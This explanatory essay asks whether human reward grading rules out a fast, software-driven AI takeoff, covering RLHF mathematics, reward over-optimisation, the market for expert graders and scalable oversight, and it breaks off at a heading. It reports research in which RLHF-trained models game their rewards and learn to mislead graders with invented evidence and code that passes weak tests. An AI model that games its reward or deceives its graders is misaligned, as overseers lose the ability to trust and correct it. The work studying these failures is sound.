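# Human Reward Grading, the Software-Only Singularity and the Possibility of Fast AI Takeoff

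## The question and its terms

An AI takeoff is the period in which AI goes from having a small influence on the world to an overwhelming one. Researchers have argued for decades about how long it would last. Those who expect a short takeoff usually point to a feedback loop in which AI systems can do AI research, so each better system can help build the next one sooner.

One objection to a fast takeoff is that language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding agents, get part of their skill from human reward grading. People judge a model's outputs, and the model trains on those judgements as its reward. People read slowly, cost money, and cannot grade work they don't understand. If every gain in ability depends on their grading, models can improve only as fast as people can grade them, and a fast takeoff may be impossible.

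### The argument in steps

Written out, the objection has three premises and a conclusion.

1. A model gains capability only when training rewards it for better outputs.
2. Rewards come from people who grade those outputs.
3. Human grades are limited.
4. So capability cannot rise fast.

The conclusion doesn't quite follow. A fixed supply of grades per year means a fixed pace of progress only if each grade adds the same amount of capability, and nothing in the list guarantees that. "Limited" is also ambiguous. It could refer to any of three different problems, which are that there are too few grades, that the grades are too poor, or that they arrive too late.

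A closely related argument concerns the text that people write rather than the grades they give. *The AI Explosion Might Never Happen*, an essay from the time of GPT-4, argues that self-improvement will not have a large impact until developers overcome the need for human data. Its author conceded that training data produced by models, then used mostly to make small models imitate large ones, might one day improve the best models too.

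### Where a reward enters training

A language model is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, called weights. Training it means changing the weights a little at a time so that the outputs improve by some measure. Developers do this in stages, each with its own measure.

The first stage is pretraining. The model receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next word (strictly, the next token, which may be only a piece of a word). The training program compares this prediction with the word that really came next and adjusts the weights to make that word more probable, repeating this over an enormous quantity of text. No person has to grade the predictions, because the text already contains the correct next word. Pretraining still depends on human work, but people did that work long ago for other reasons.

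Fine-tuning, in the narrow sense, repeats the procedure on a smaller and more carefully chosen set of examples, such as questions with expert-written answers. People put new hours into this step, but they use them to produce demonstrations, which the model learns to imitate.

In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own attempts at a task, and a grading process gives each attempt a number called the reward. The training program then shifts the weights so that high-reward attempts become more likely and low-reward attempts less likely. If a model tries the same algebra problem sixteen times and gets it right four times, the four correct attempts might earn a 1 and the other twelve a 0. After the update, the model is somewhat more likely to use the kind of working that led to the right answer. Nobody had to show the model that working, which is why reinforcement learning can in principle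 take a model past the best examples in its training text.

The update needs only the number, which can come from a person, from a reward model (a second model trained to predict the grade a person would give), from an automatic check such as a test suite (a verifiable reward), or from another AI model that follows written principles (AI feedback). The mathematics therefore doesn't require a human grader, and the premise that rewards come from people is a claim about which kinds of work lack a good substitute for one. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) report in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that recent progress in mathematics and coding has relied on synthetic data and on fast, verifiable feedback. They think the key open question about data is how far that approach extends beyond such fields. The author list includes Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, and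 staff of OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the companies whose progress is at issue.

The premise that capability needs reward is also shaky as it stands. Pretraining produces a great deal of capability without any reward, and some software advances don't change what a model can do. If an engineer halves the computing that a model needs to run, the company can run twice as many copies on the same machines, and no one has to grade any outputs to achieve this. If the engineer is itself an AI system, it owes its skill to earlier training, some of it on human grades, but those grades have already been collected. The defensible version of the premise is narrower: once a model has learned what it can from imitation, further gains in capability need some signal that distinguishes better attempts from worse ones.

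### Too few grades, poor grades, late grades

In the simplest case, progress depends on the quantity of grading, and every gain needs new human hours. Suppose each step up in ability takes 100,000 hours of grading. The pace of progress is then proportional to the hours people put in, and a company that wants to go twelve times as fast needs twelve times as many graders. A rich company could perhaps manage that once, but not again every few months, so progress could not keep accelerating. This argument assumes that the hours needed per step stay the same. If better software learns more from each grade (a property called label efficiency), the same staff can support faster progress. A similar limit appears elsewhere in AI. Chan and colleagues cite a forecast that the supply of internet text will grow too slowly to sustain even the current rate of progress past 2028.

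More hours of grading don't solve the problem of quality. If no grader can follow a proof, hiring a thousand more people who can't follow it either won't help much. This limits how capable a model can become in fields that have no other way to check the work, but not how fast it gets there. A model could reach the limit in a week. The limit would also differ between fields. Chan and colleagues raise a version of the problem when they write that people may struggle to produce useful demonstrations for superhuman systems. The parallel is loose, since people can often judge work that they couldn't have done themselves.

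Human grading can also cause delay. Even if grades are plentiful and good, each round of improvement may have to wait for a person to finish grading. If that takes a week, there can be at most 52 rounds in a year. The LessWrong Wiki's *AI takeoff* gives an older version of this idea as one reason to expect a gradual takeoff: an AI may rely on feedback from the real world, which has to play out in real time. Delay sets a minimum generation time, meaning the time that one full round of the loop takes, but it doesn't limit the ability an AI can eventually reach. How much the delay matters depends on what else is slow. Training runs for the largest models can take three months or more, by Chan and colleagues' account, and a week of grading adds little to thirteen weeks of training. If the rest of the round took only a day, that week would make up most of the generation time.

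Evidence about one of these dependences often has little bearing on the others. For example, an experiment in which a model learns as much from a tenth of the grades weakens the argument from quantity but doesn't affect the argument from quality.

### How fast is fast?

The word "takeoff" has carried several meanings, and the grading argument is much stronger against some of them than against others.

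The idea goes back to the statistician I. J. Good. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1966, often dated to 1965), he imagined a machine that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one such activity, so the machine could design a better one. Good expected an "intelligence explosion" to follow but gave no timescale for it.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, argued for a fast takeoff in a long exchange of blog posts with the economist Robin Hanson. Dai and Crowley date the exchange to late 2008 in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*. By "fast" Yudkowsky meant weeks or hours rather than years or decades. The philosopher Nick Bostrom later defined three speeds in his book *Superintelligence*. According to a summary by AI Impacts, a research group that studies AI forecasting, a slow takeoff takes decades or centuries,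 a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days.

In *Takeoff speeds*, Paul Christiano (2018) defined takeoff speed by the growth of world output rather than by measuring the machine itself. He called a takeoff slow if output doubles over some complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Output doubles in about 23 years at 3% annual growth, and in four years at about 19%. Even a "slow" takeoff would be the fastest growth in the history of the world economy.

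Yudkowsky objected in Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), a transcript of their discussion. He expected economic growth to stay near 5% a year until an abrupt end, without a four-year doubling first, partly because he thought regulation and slow institutions keep capable systems out of the economy. For example, an AI that designs a vaccine in an hour instead of a day changes little if design time was not the main obstacle.

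Measuring takeoff by output also has an arithmetical problem. *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* presents the case of an AI sector that grows gradually but is such a small share of the economy that nobody notices it in the totals until late. As an invented example, suppose AI accounts for a thousandth of world output and grows tenfold every year, while everything else grows at 3%. Total output then rises by about 4% in the first year, 12% in the second and 80% in the third, and it more than quintuples in the fourth. Christiano's test would class this as a fast takeoff, although AI grew at a constant rate. *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds* objects at greater length to using economic growth as a stand-in for AI progress, or at least to doing so without caution.

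In a report for Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), Tom Davidson defined takeoff as the time from AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, to AI that could automate all of them. Bostrom had instead measured from human-level AI. Davidson's best guess was that takeoff by his definition would take about three years, and that superintelligence would follow one to twelve months later. People have often called this forecast "slow takeoff". Others who use that label expect only one to three years between roughly human-level systems and vastly superhuman ones, so "slow" does not mean decades here.

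By 2026 the usage had changed again. Chan and colleagues define an intelligence explosion as a dramatic, AI-driven acceleration that compresses advances that would otherwise take years into months or less, though they admit this is hard to pin down precisely. Most of what they describe would count only as moderate on Bostrom's scale. Still, their definition is the most useful for the question of grading, because grading bears on how quickly AI systems improve and has little to do with how quickly businesses adopt them. From here on, fast takeoff therefore means AI progress that compresses years of advances at the present pace into months or less.

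The choice matters because if each round of improvement has to wait a week for human graders, a takeoff over a few hours is impossible. A takeoff over three months would still have room for a dozen rounds, and whether that is enough depends on how much each round improves the AI.

### The route through software

AI could speed up its own progress by improving hardware (better chips, or more of them) or software. Chan and colleagues use "software" to mean the data, algorithms, code and working processes that go into building AI. Software improvements include cheaper ways to train and run models, better training environments, and entirely new approaches.

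Producing more chips depends on manufacturing and construction cycles that typically last years, whereas a company can use an improved AI system in its own research almost at once. The grading argument therefore has to be tested against the software route in particular, because if fast takeoff required new factories, human graders would hardly be the main constraint on it.

A software-only singularity, also called a software intelligence explosion, is an acceleration in AI progress that comes from AI systems improving AI software while the stock of computing hardware stays fixed. Despite the name, the acceleration would eventually end, because computation has physical limits. Whether it would start depends largely on whether research gets harder faster than the automated researchers get better, a balance that economists express as the returns to research effort, *r*. Companies have already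 begun to automate parts of this research. Anthropic reports that AI systems wrote over 80% of its approved code in May 2026, up from a low single-digit percentage in January 2025. But writing code is only part of research, and Chan and colleagues judge that the gains from automation are not yet large enough to set off an explosion.

The claim that human grading rules out fast takeoff by this route is a strong one. Its defenders have to show that every workable path to rapid software progress depends on human graders, and will still depend on them as the systems improve. The claim fails if even one path avoids human graders and leads to enough progress for a fast takeoff.

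The claim that human grading slows a takeoff is much easier to defend, but also much less reassuring. Suppose a takeoff would have fit three years of progress into three months, and grading halves its speed. The same progress then takes six months, which is still a fast takeoff. Grading would have to cut the speed to a quarter for that progress to take a full year.

Grading might also limit only some abilities. Chan and colleagues think it possible that AI systems will become superhuman in narrow fields such as mathematics or cyber operations long before they do so in general. Such a limit would do little to prevent a software-only singularity if it did not apply to AI research.

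## How human grades train a model

The more hours of human grading each gain in ability takes, the more grading limits progress. A person could score every attempt a model makes, but reinforcement learning needs so many attempts that this would usually cost far too much. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) addressed this problem for simulated robots and Atari video games, where a program may need thousands of hours of play to become good. They had people judge a small sample of the play, trained a second model to predict those judgements, and used its predictions as the reward for the rest. Developers later applied this method, called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), to language models.

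### Turning comparisons into scores

For a language model, the process starts with a prompt, such as a request to summarise a news article. The model writes several answers, which differ because it picks each word partly at random, according to the probabilities it has computed. A person then chooses the best answer or ranks them all.

Graders usually find it easier to compare two answers than to score each one. Two graders may disagree about what deserves seven out of ten and still agree that one summary is better than another. Christiano and colleagues found that comparisons were easier for people to give in some domains and just as useful for learning what people wanted.

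Reinforcement learning needs a number for each answer, though, and a comparison gives only an order. The usual way to get from one to the other is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. It assumes that every answer has a hidden score, and that the gap between two scores determines how often people prefer one answer to the other. If R(x, a) is the score of answer a to prompt x, the probability that a person prefers a to b is

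P(a preferred to b) = exp R(x, a) / [exp R(x, a) + exp R(x, b)]

where exp is the exponential function. Equal scores give a probability of 50%. A lead of 1 gives 73%, and a lead of 2 gives 88%. Elo ratings in chess work in much the same way, since the gap between two players' ratings gives an estimate of the chance that one will beat the other.

Nobody can observe the hidden scores, so developers train a reward model to estimate them. This is typically a language model that engineers have altered to produce a single number instead of the next word. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, trained theirs to minimise the following loss:

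Loss = − average over D of log S( R(x, y⁺) − R(x, y⁻) )

D is the set of human comparisons, x is a prompt, y⁺ is the answer the person preferred and y⁻ is the one they rejected. R is now the reward model's score, which depends on its weights. S is the logistic function, S(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)), which converts a gap in scores into the Bradley–Terry probability above. The loss is small when the reward model gives a high probability to the choices people made. A pair contributes 0.13 to the average if the model scores the preferred answer 2 points higher than the rejected one, and 2.13 if it scores it 2 points lower. Training changes the weights to reduce the loss.

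Ranking a set of answers compares every pair of them, so four answers give six comparisons and nine give 36. Ouyang and colleagues averaged over the pairs from each prompt so that long rankings didn't dominate training.

The formula uses only the differences between scores, so adding 100 to every score would change nothing. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical treatment of deep learning, therefore warns against reading a reward model's output as an absolute measurement. A high score means people would probably prefer that answer to the others, but all of the answers could be bad.

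### Practice without a grader

Once the reward model exists, its scores can serve as the rewards in reinforcement learning. The quantity to maximise is

Objective = average of [ R(x, y) − κ log( π(y | x) / π₀(y | x) ) ]

The average is over prompts x and the answers y that the model writes to them. The model now gives answer y probability π(y | x), and the starting model gave it probability π₀(y | x). The developer chooses the positive number κ, which sets the strength of the penalty for drifting from the starting model. An answer whose probability hasn't changed has no penalty. If training has made an answer 20 times as likely, the penalty with κ at 0.1 lowers its reward by about 0.3, because the natural logarithm of 20 is about 3.

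The reward model learned from a limited range of answers, so its scores become less reliable on answers unlike those. Without the penalty, training would favour answers that the reward model overrates. Ouyang and colleagues also mixed some ordinary next-word prediction into this stage, because the language model otherwise got worse at several standard language tests.

One batch of grades supports only a limited amount of improvement. To go further, developers can ask people to compare answers from the improved model, retrain the reward model and repeat the process. Christiano and colleagues collected comparisons throughout training, and found that this improved the results and stopped the program from exploiting flaws in the learned reward. People compared clips while the program kept practising, so it didn't have to wait for a grade after each attempt.

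### How far a grade can stretch

In the robot experiments, 700 comparisons were enough to train the program on a task. Contractors took three to five seconds on an average comparison, so this was less than an hour of work. Across all the experiments with real human graders, each task needed between 30 minutes and five hours of their time, and they judged less than 1% of the program's interactions with its environment. The method also taught a simulated robot to do a backflip from about an hour of feedback, even though it isn't obvious how to write a formula that rewards a good backflip. But these clips lasted one or two seconds and anyone could judge them at a glance, while a legal brief takes far longer to read.

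The best-documented early case with language models is InstructGPT, which Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI built from GPT-3. They hired about 40 contractors, who wrote answers to about 13,000 prompts for the first stage, imitation. For the reward model, contractors ranked four to nine answers to each of about 33,000 prompts, which gives at least 198,000 pairs of answers to compare. The reinforcement learning stage used another 31,000 prompts, with no human grading of the answers.

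This small amount of labour greatly improved the model. Graders preferred the answers of a small InstructGPT to those of the original GPT-3, which had over a hundred times as many weights. Fine-tuning the largest version took less than 2% of the computing used to train GPT-3. InstructGPT also followed instructions better than GPT-3 when they involved computer code or languages other than English, though both made up a tiny part of its fine-tuning data.

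There are limits to what 40 people can teach a model. GPT-3 could already do many of these tasks if the user phrased the request carefully, so much of the gain came from making existing ability easier to reach. The grades were also noisy, as contractors agreed with one another only about 73% of the time. A reward model was about 70% accurate at predicting the choices of contractors it hadn't learned from, which is close to the contractors' own consistency. The contractors' errors are a separate problem from the number of hours they work.

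RLHF already weakens the premise that rewards come from people who grade the outputs. In the last stage of InstructGPT's training, every reward came from a reward model. People had ranked outputs earlier to train that model, and the developers could then use it to grade as many new outputs as they liked.

### What paid experts do now

According to 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), a Chinese feature whose title means "Their new job is teaching AI to replace them", chatbots trained on human ratings became good at sounding clever but remained too unreliable for much practical work. Software was an exception because a computer can check whether code runs. For fields without such a check, AI companies began paying professionals to write down what good work looks like.

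The feature follows a writer, identified by the pseudonym Katya, who had lost her work to automation and joined a project at Mercor, a company that recruits experts for AI developers. Several hundred people there were inventing questions a user might ask. For each question, they wrote an ideal answer and then a rubric, which is a detailed list of what made the answer ideal. For a question about a lease, one line of the rubric might require the answer to mention the notice period. Each task took several hours, and other workers reviewed the result. A rubric takes longer to write than a ranking, but another model can use it to grade any number of answers.

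Experts also produce demonstrations. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) cites reports that OpenAI's Project Mercury paid former investment bankers to build financial models as training examples. Some people still do plain grading. Katya's next job was to rate chatbot conversations, and Mint's *Job seekers find a new source of income* describes a video editor who rates AI-generated clips.

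A growing share of the money goes into training environments, which are simulated workplaces where a model can act. Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people in this business for a 2026 FAQ published by Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI trends. One of their examples is an imitation of Airbnb. The task might be to find the cheapest two-bedroom listing in a city on certain dates, and a program checks the answer. They report these prices:

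| Item | Reported price |
|---|---|
| One task with its grader | Usually $200 to $2,000, rarely $20,000 |
| Simple copy of a website | About $20,000 |
| Detailed copy of a product such as Slack | About $300,000 |
| Contract with an AI developer | Often six or seven figures per quarter |

The computing used to train a model on a task often costs more than the task itself. Barber and Denain cite an estimate by Mechanize, a company that builds environments, that developers spend about $2,400 on computing per task during reinforcement learning. They also cite a September 2025 report that Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion on environments in the following year. If all of that went on tasks, it would buy at least 500,000 at the usual prices. For comparison, OpenAI was projected to spend about $19 billion on research computing in 2026.

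One task can yield many grades. Some interviewees wanted tasks that a model solves at least once in 64 or 128 attempts, and an automatic grader can mark every attempt without anyone present. However, tasks become less useful as models improve. If every attempt succeeds, the scores are all the same and the model cannot learn from them. One interviewee suggested dropping a task once the model solves it about 70% of the time.

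Experts therefore have to keep writing harder problems. Dagens PS's *Så mycket tjänar läkare och jurister på att träna AI*, a Swedish report on the industry, describes a mathematician, Bogdan Grechuk, who writes problems that he is convinced no model will solve for two years. He then enters them into the latest version of ChatGPT and gets an answer within half an hour. This system keeps requiring human work, even though no person reads every attempt.

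### How many hours are for sale?

Mercor says it pays its experts over $4 million a day, at an average of $111 an hour, according to Dagens PS. That is roughly 36,000 hours a day, or 4,500 people working eight hours each. The total has some independent support. 茄子 (2026), in *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年*, relays a report by The Information, based on a financial document, that about two thirds of Mercor's revenue goes to contractors. Revenue was running at $2 billion a year in June 2026, which implies payments of about $3.7 million a day. Mercor is one of several such companies.

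In October 2026 recruiters were advertising up to $400 an hour for attorneys, $170 for condensed matter physicists and $120 for software engineers, according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026), citing Bloomberg. Investors evidently expect demand to last. In *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy*, Mercor's chief executive, Foody (2026), announced $750 million of new funding at a valuation of $20 billion.

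Foody has also said that AI companies want three to four times as much work as Mercor can supply. He has an interest in saying so, but the people Barber and Denain interviewed also described trouble expanding. One founder said that finding experts isn't that hard, but managing them and checking their work is hard. A company has to make sure, for instance, that its contractors aren't handing the work to a chatbot. Mint reports that Mercor has caught some doing this and requires its contractors to use time-tracking software.

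The supply of human grading can still grow quickly. Mercor's annualized revenue doubled in the four months to June. If grading hours grew at that pace, a twelvefold increase would take a little over 14 months. That is too slow for a takeoff that needs twelve times the grading within a few months, unless label efficiency also rises.

### The arithmetic of longer tasks

Models are taking on longer tasks, which take longer to grade. Suppose, for illustration, that a company wants people to grade 10,000 finished tasks, each of which would take a professional eight hours, and that grading takes a tenth as long as doing the work. Grading would then take 48 minutes per task and 8,000 hours in total. At Mercor's average rate, this would cost about $890,000.

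If each task is a month's work, or 160 hours, grading one takes 16 hours and grading the batch takes 160,000. A team of 1,000 graders working 40 hours a week would finish in four weeks. This would cost about $18 million, roughly a thousandth of OpenAI's projected budget for research computing. Mercor currently supplies that many hours of work in less than five days.

The weakest assumption here is that grading takes a tenth as long as the original work. A grader who has to repeat parts of a research project to check it might need half as long. The batch would then take 800,000 hours and cost about $89 million, and finishing it in four weeks would require 5,000 graders. A large AI company could still afford this occasionally, but grading a new batch every week would occupy 20,000 people full time.

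Extra graders also shorten the wait, up to a point. With 10,000 of them and the original assumption of a tenth, each grades one task and the batch is ready after two working days. Going faster would mean splitting the grading of each task among several people, which is possible only for some work.

Some work can't be graded properly when it is finished, however many people read it. Cotra's *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI* imagines a company that trains one model on many kinds of task, with rewards from human judgement and other measures. For business advice, the reward could depend partly on what happens when people act on it. If the advice is to launch a product, the results might take six months. With more staff, the company could test 20,000 pieces of advice at once instead of 10,000, but the results would still take six months. If each round of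 training had to wait for them, the company could run only two rounds a year.

A company can get more grades by hiring more graders, but it still has to wait for the results of a launch. To avoid the wait, it could reward the model according to an expert's forecast of those results, but the forecast's accuracy would then limit the quality of the training.

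## How far human judgement can take a model

An expert who grades business advice by forecasting its results decides whether the advice is good before anyone has seen its consequences. *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (Silver and Sutton, 2025) calls this prejudgement, and argues that training a model on such grades usually leads to an "impenetrable ceiling" on the model's performance, because the model can't discover strategies that its graders fail to appreciate.

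Suppose strong Go players trained a program by rating each of its moves. If the program tried a good move that broke their rules of thumb, they would rate it poorly, and training would make the program play it less often. AlphaZero instead learned from the results of games against itself and found strategies that changed how people play chess and Go.

The argument allows for human grading that is based on results. If someone eats a cake and reports that it tasted good, that report is what Silver and Sutton call a grounded reward. An expert who rates the recipe is only judging the cake before anyone has tasted it.

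### Training too hard on an imperfect grader

A model can stop improving well before it reaches the limits of its graders' judgement, because it usually trains on scores from a reward model that only approximates that judgement. The harder training pushes for high scores, the more it favours answers that the reward model overrates, and past some point the scores keep rising while the answers get worse. This is called reward over-optimisation, and it is a case of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

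Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the effect. Enough human grades would have cost too much, so they had a large reward model stand in for the people and treated its score as the truth. They used its preferences to train smaller reward models, optimised a language model against one of these, and tracked the true score. In some runs the language model wrote n answers to each prompt and the small reward model picked the best one, a method called best-of-n. In others they used reinforcement learning. These formulas fitted the results:

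Best-of-n: R(d) = d (α − β d)

Reinforcement learning: R(d) = d (α − β log d)

R is the average gain in true score over the starting model. The distance from that model, d, is the square root of the average of log(π/π₀) over the optimised model's answers, where log(π/π₀) is the log ratio in the drift penalty. The constants α and β differ between the two methods. Roughly, α reflects the real improvement and β reflects the damage from the reward model's errors.

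In the best-of-n formula, the true score peaks at d = α/2β. With the invented values α = 1 and β = 0.2, this is d = 2.5, or picking the best of about 1,400 answers. Picking from a larger set would make the chosen answers worse, even though the small reward model would score them higher. With reinforcement learning, the peak comes at d = exp(α/β − 1). Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 answers, and it then predicted the results for up to 60,000.

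Random error in the scores causes part of the problem, but unfamiliar answers cause more of it. If the longer answer was better in every comparison used to train a reward model, the model may give a high score to an answer that is far too long. The 2026 paper *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* treats a grader's score as the sum of true quality, bias and noise, and defines reward hacking as training that increases the bias.

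More comparisons and larger reward models both improved the true score in the experiments by Gao and colleagues. The drift penalty didn't raise the peak true score and worked much like stopping training early. Fresh grades should help more. If developers split the same distance d into k rounds and retrain the reward model on new grades in each, the formula implies an extra gain of βd log k. Ten rounds would add about 2.3βd, but doubling that gain would take a hundred. Gao and colleagues derived this by assuming that α and β stay constant and that distances add up across rounds, and left those assumptions for later work to test. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, also describes diminishing gains from repeated retraining. If every round has to wait for people to grade outputs, using retraining to reduce over-optimisation also adds to the delay.

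Later work has found the same rise and fall elsewhere. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) covers methods that train on comparisons directly, without a separate reward model, and the reinforcement learning formula fitted those too. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained models on medical questions, using a weaker AI judge to grade answers against a rubric, and had a stronger AI judge mark the models on a separate medical test. The stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then fell, while the weaker judge's score on the same test kept rising to 72%. In the science version of the experiment, the stronger judge's score fell by about 22 points from its peak.

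Yang and colleagues then removed a random part of each rubric at every training step, so that the model couldn't rely on meeting the same few criteria. The science score still fell, but ended near 53% instead of 46%. The peak scores hardly changed. They had used the cheaper judge because the stronger one cost about 20 times as much, so a developer willing to pay more could probably have trained for longer before the decline began.

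### What more grades can buy

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out how the best achievable gain depends on the number of comparisons. In their theory it grows roughly as

√ min(log M, K)

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the permitted drift from the starting model, equal to d² in the notation above. If K is large enough, going from 1,000 comparisons to a million raises the achievable gain by only about 41%. The reason is that optimisation resembles picking the largest of many random numbers. A longer list has a larger maximum, but the maximum grows very slowly with the length of the list.

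They tested the formula with 600 to 300,000 comparisons, again using a large reward model in place of people. The formula fitted much better than straight-line or square-root growth in M. The pattern also held when they added enough noise to reverse a third of the labels.

This suggests that a company would do little to speed up one round of training by hiring a thousand times as many graders. But the theory assumes a fixed starting model and comparisons chosen in advance. Once a model has improved, people can compare its new answers, and the theory doesn't cover how much that would help. It also doesn't test the limits of human judgement, because the large reward model's preferences are correct by definition.

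### When the graders are wrong

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, used tasks with known answers, so they could check the human graders as well as the model. For reading comprehension, 35 people had three minutes to choose between two answers about a passage of roughly 5,000 tokens, with the help of the model's argument for one of them. For programming, ten students had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct and could run tests on it. Each group judged outputs from before and after training without knowing which was which.

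In reading comprehension, the training reward came from a reward model trained either on general chatbot preferences or on people's judgements of similar arguments. The programming reward was designed to imitate how the students checked code. A pilot study found that they wrote a couple of simple tests, so a program was rewarded for passing the two simplest tests available.

| Task and reward | Change in human approval | Graders' error rate | Share of wrong outputs that graders accepted |
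|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, general preferences | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Reading, task-specific judgements | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programming, two simple tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The models' actual correctness barely changed. In the task-specific case, people did worse than chance at judging the trained model's answers. The trained model invented more convincing evidence and argued more consistently for wrong answers. Its programs became harder to read, and wrong ones often passed every test the students wrote, even though the students spent slightly longer on its programs and wrote slightly more tests.

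Wen and colleagues also trained models with true correctness as the reward. Those models did become more accurate, and their mistakes misled people far less often. The other models could therefore have learned more with a better reward.

But human judgement can go further than it did in this experiment. The reading answers that counted as correct came from groups of three to five people with no time limit, so people could judge these questions if they had longer than three minutes. Up to a point, a company can get better grades by giving graders more time. The experiment also used small models by current standards, and Wen and colleagues didn't test graders of different skill levels.

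*Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports a similar pattern. After training on human feedback, more than 80% of a model's responses received the top rating, a 48% increase, but the model also made more unverified claims and used more weasel words. Some grades may not reflect a stable opinion. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi et al., 2026) reports that removing the least consistent graders from data about harmful content changed the majority verdict for 18.6% of prompts. That result is about values, so it has less bearing on whether people can grade a proof or a program.

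### Judging is often easier than producing

A person can often choose the better of two answers without being able to write either. Someone who couldn't have found a proof may still be able to check each line, and most readers can tell a good novel from a bad one without being able to write one. Graders only need to know which of the model's current attempts is better, not what the best possible answer looks like. A long series of such choices can take the model far beyond anything its graders could have produced.

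The grades don't need to be very reliable either, provided that the errors are independent. If each grader picks the better answer 60% of the time, a majority of 101 graders will pick it about 98% of the time. Errors that graders share, such as falling for the same persuasive wrong answer, do more damage than independent errors caused by tiredness. If a common misconception lowers each grader's accuracy to 45%, the majority will be right only about 16% of the time, and adding more graders will make this worse.

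Human grading stops improving a model when graders can no longer tell which of its best answers is better. *Chasing the Tail* (2025) argues that how well training works depends much more on the reward's accuracy among high-quality answers than on its overall accuracy. Graders who can only spot bad answers may therefore be of little use in training a model that no longer gives them.

The gap in difficulty between judging and producing is also smaller for some kinds of work. On a long project, an early mistake may not show in the final report. A program's security is hard to judge because the grader has to rule out every flaw, since an attacker needs only one. When results take years to arrive, an expert's forecast of them may be no better than the model's. A grader without the right expertise may prefer the clearer of two proofs, and training will then reward clarity whether or not the proof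 is valid.

### Giving graders AI help

Scalable oversight is the problem of supervising AI systems that are more capable than their supervisors. Most proposed solutions break a hard judgement into easier ones and use AI for part of the work.

The simplest way to help a person grade answers is a critique model, which lists possible flaws for the person to check. Finding a bug in 2,000 lines of code may take days, but confirming that line 840 contains one may take a minute. In a debate, two AI systems argue for opposing answers and a person picks the winner. Researchers hope that a false argument will have a weak step and that the opponent will point to it, so that the judge has to assess only that step.

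Recursive reward modelling extends the idea over several generations. People first train a model on tasks they can grade alone, then use it to help them grade a harder task. The model they train on that task becomes the next assistant. For example, one assistant might check the calculations in a research plan and another might summarise the relevant papers, leaving the person to judge the plan as a whole. Errors can build up over the generations. If each generation had an independent 90% chance of being graded well enough, the chance that all of the first five were would be only 59%.

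Help from a single AI system is risky because the helper may be wrong. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025), people answered quiz questions more accurately when a persuader argued for the truth and less accurately when it argued for a falsehood. Both human persuaders and Claude 3.5 Sonnet had these effects, and Claude's were somewhat larger. Even an honest assistant may add little. *Confirmation bias* (2025) concludes that it is hard to usefully help people judge an AI system they know is usually right. If the system is right 90% of the time, someone who accepts all its answers will also be right 90% of the time, so help is useful only if it raises their accuracy above 90%.

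Debate has done better in recent tests. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) asked people with mainstream or sceptical views to judge claims about COVID-19. Debate raised their accuracy by 6.9%, while consultancy, where only one AI system makes a case, lowered it by 1.3%. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), human accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%, which still left more than two in five answers wrong.

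AI judges gave mixed results. In the COVID-19 study, AI judges imitating the participants were right 78.5% of the time after a debate, compared with 70.1% for the participants. In one version of the 2026 test, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4% but lowered Claude Sonnet 4's from 85.3% to 78.9%, though Claude's drop could have been due to chance.

Debate seems to become less reliable as the gap in ability widens between an overseer and the system it oversees. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) summarises 2025 work by Engels and colleagues, who tested oversight methods in four games. Debate had the highest success rate for a given gap, but every method did worse as the overseen system became stronger.

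### Does the ceiling move?

The limit on what a model can learn from human grades can rise, because people judge better with more time and, in at least some tests, with AI help. If the AI assistants improve along with the model in training, the gap between them could stay small, and people could keep giving useful grades for work they couldn't have judged alone.

It is much less clear how far the ceiling can move. To measure a judge's accuracy, researchers need questions with known answers, so experiments with human judges can't directly show what happens when nobody can check the work. The gap between the person and the model would keep growing even if the assistants kept up with the model. At some point the person would mostly be deciding which AI system to trust. The drop in success that Engels and colleagues found is a reason to doubt that this would keep working indefinitely.

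Reading time would be a smaller problem. If a person needed 20 minutes to judge a debate, 10,000 debates would take about 3,300 hours, less than a tenth of the hours Mercor's experts work in a day. People could do that much reading during a fast takeoff, so the case for a human ceiling depends mainly on whether assisted judges would still be right often enough.

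## Rewards that need no human grader

How well people can judge AI work matters only if training depends on their judgement. Several other sources of reward don't need a person to grade each attempt, though they all need some human work.

### Self-play

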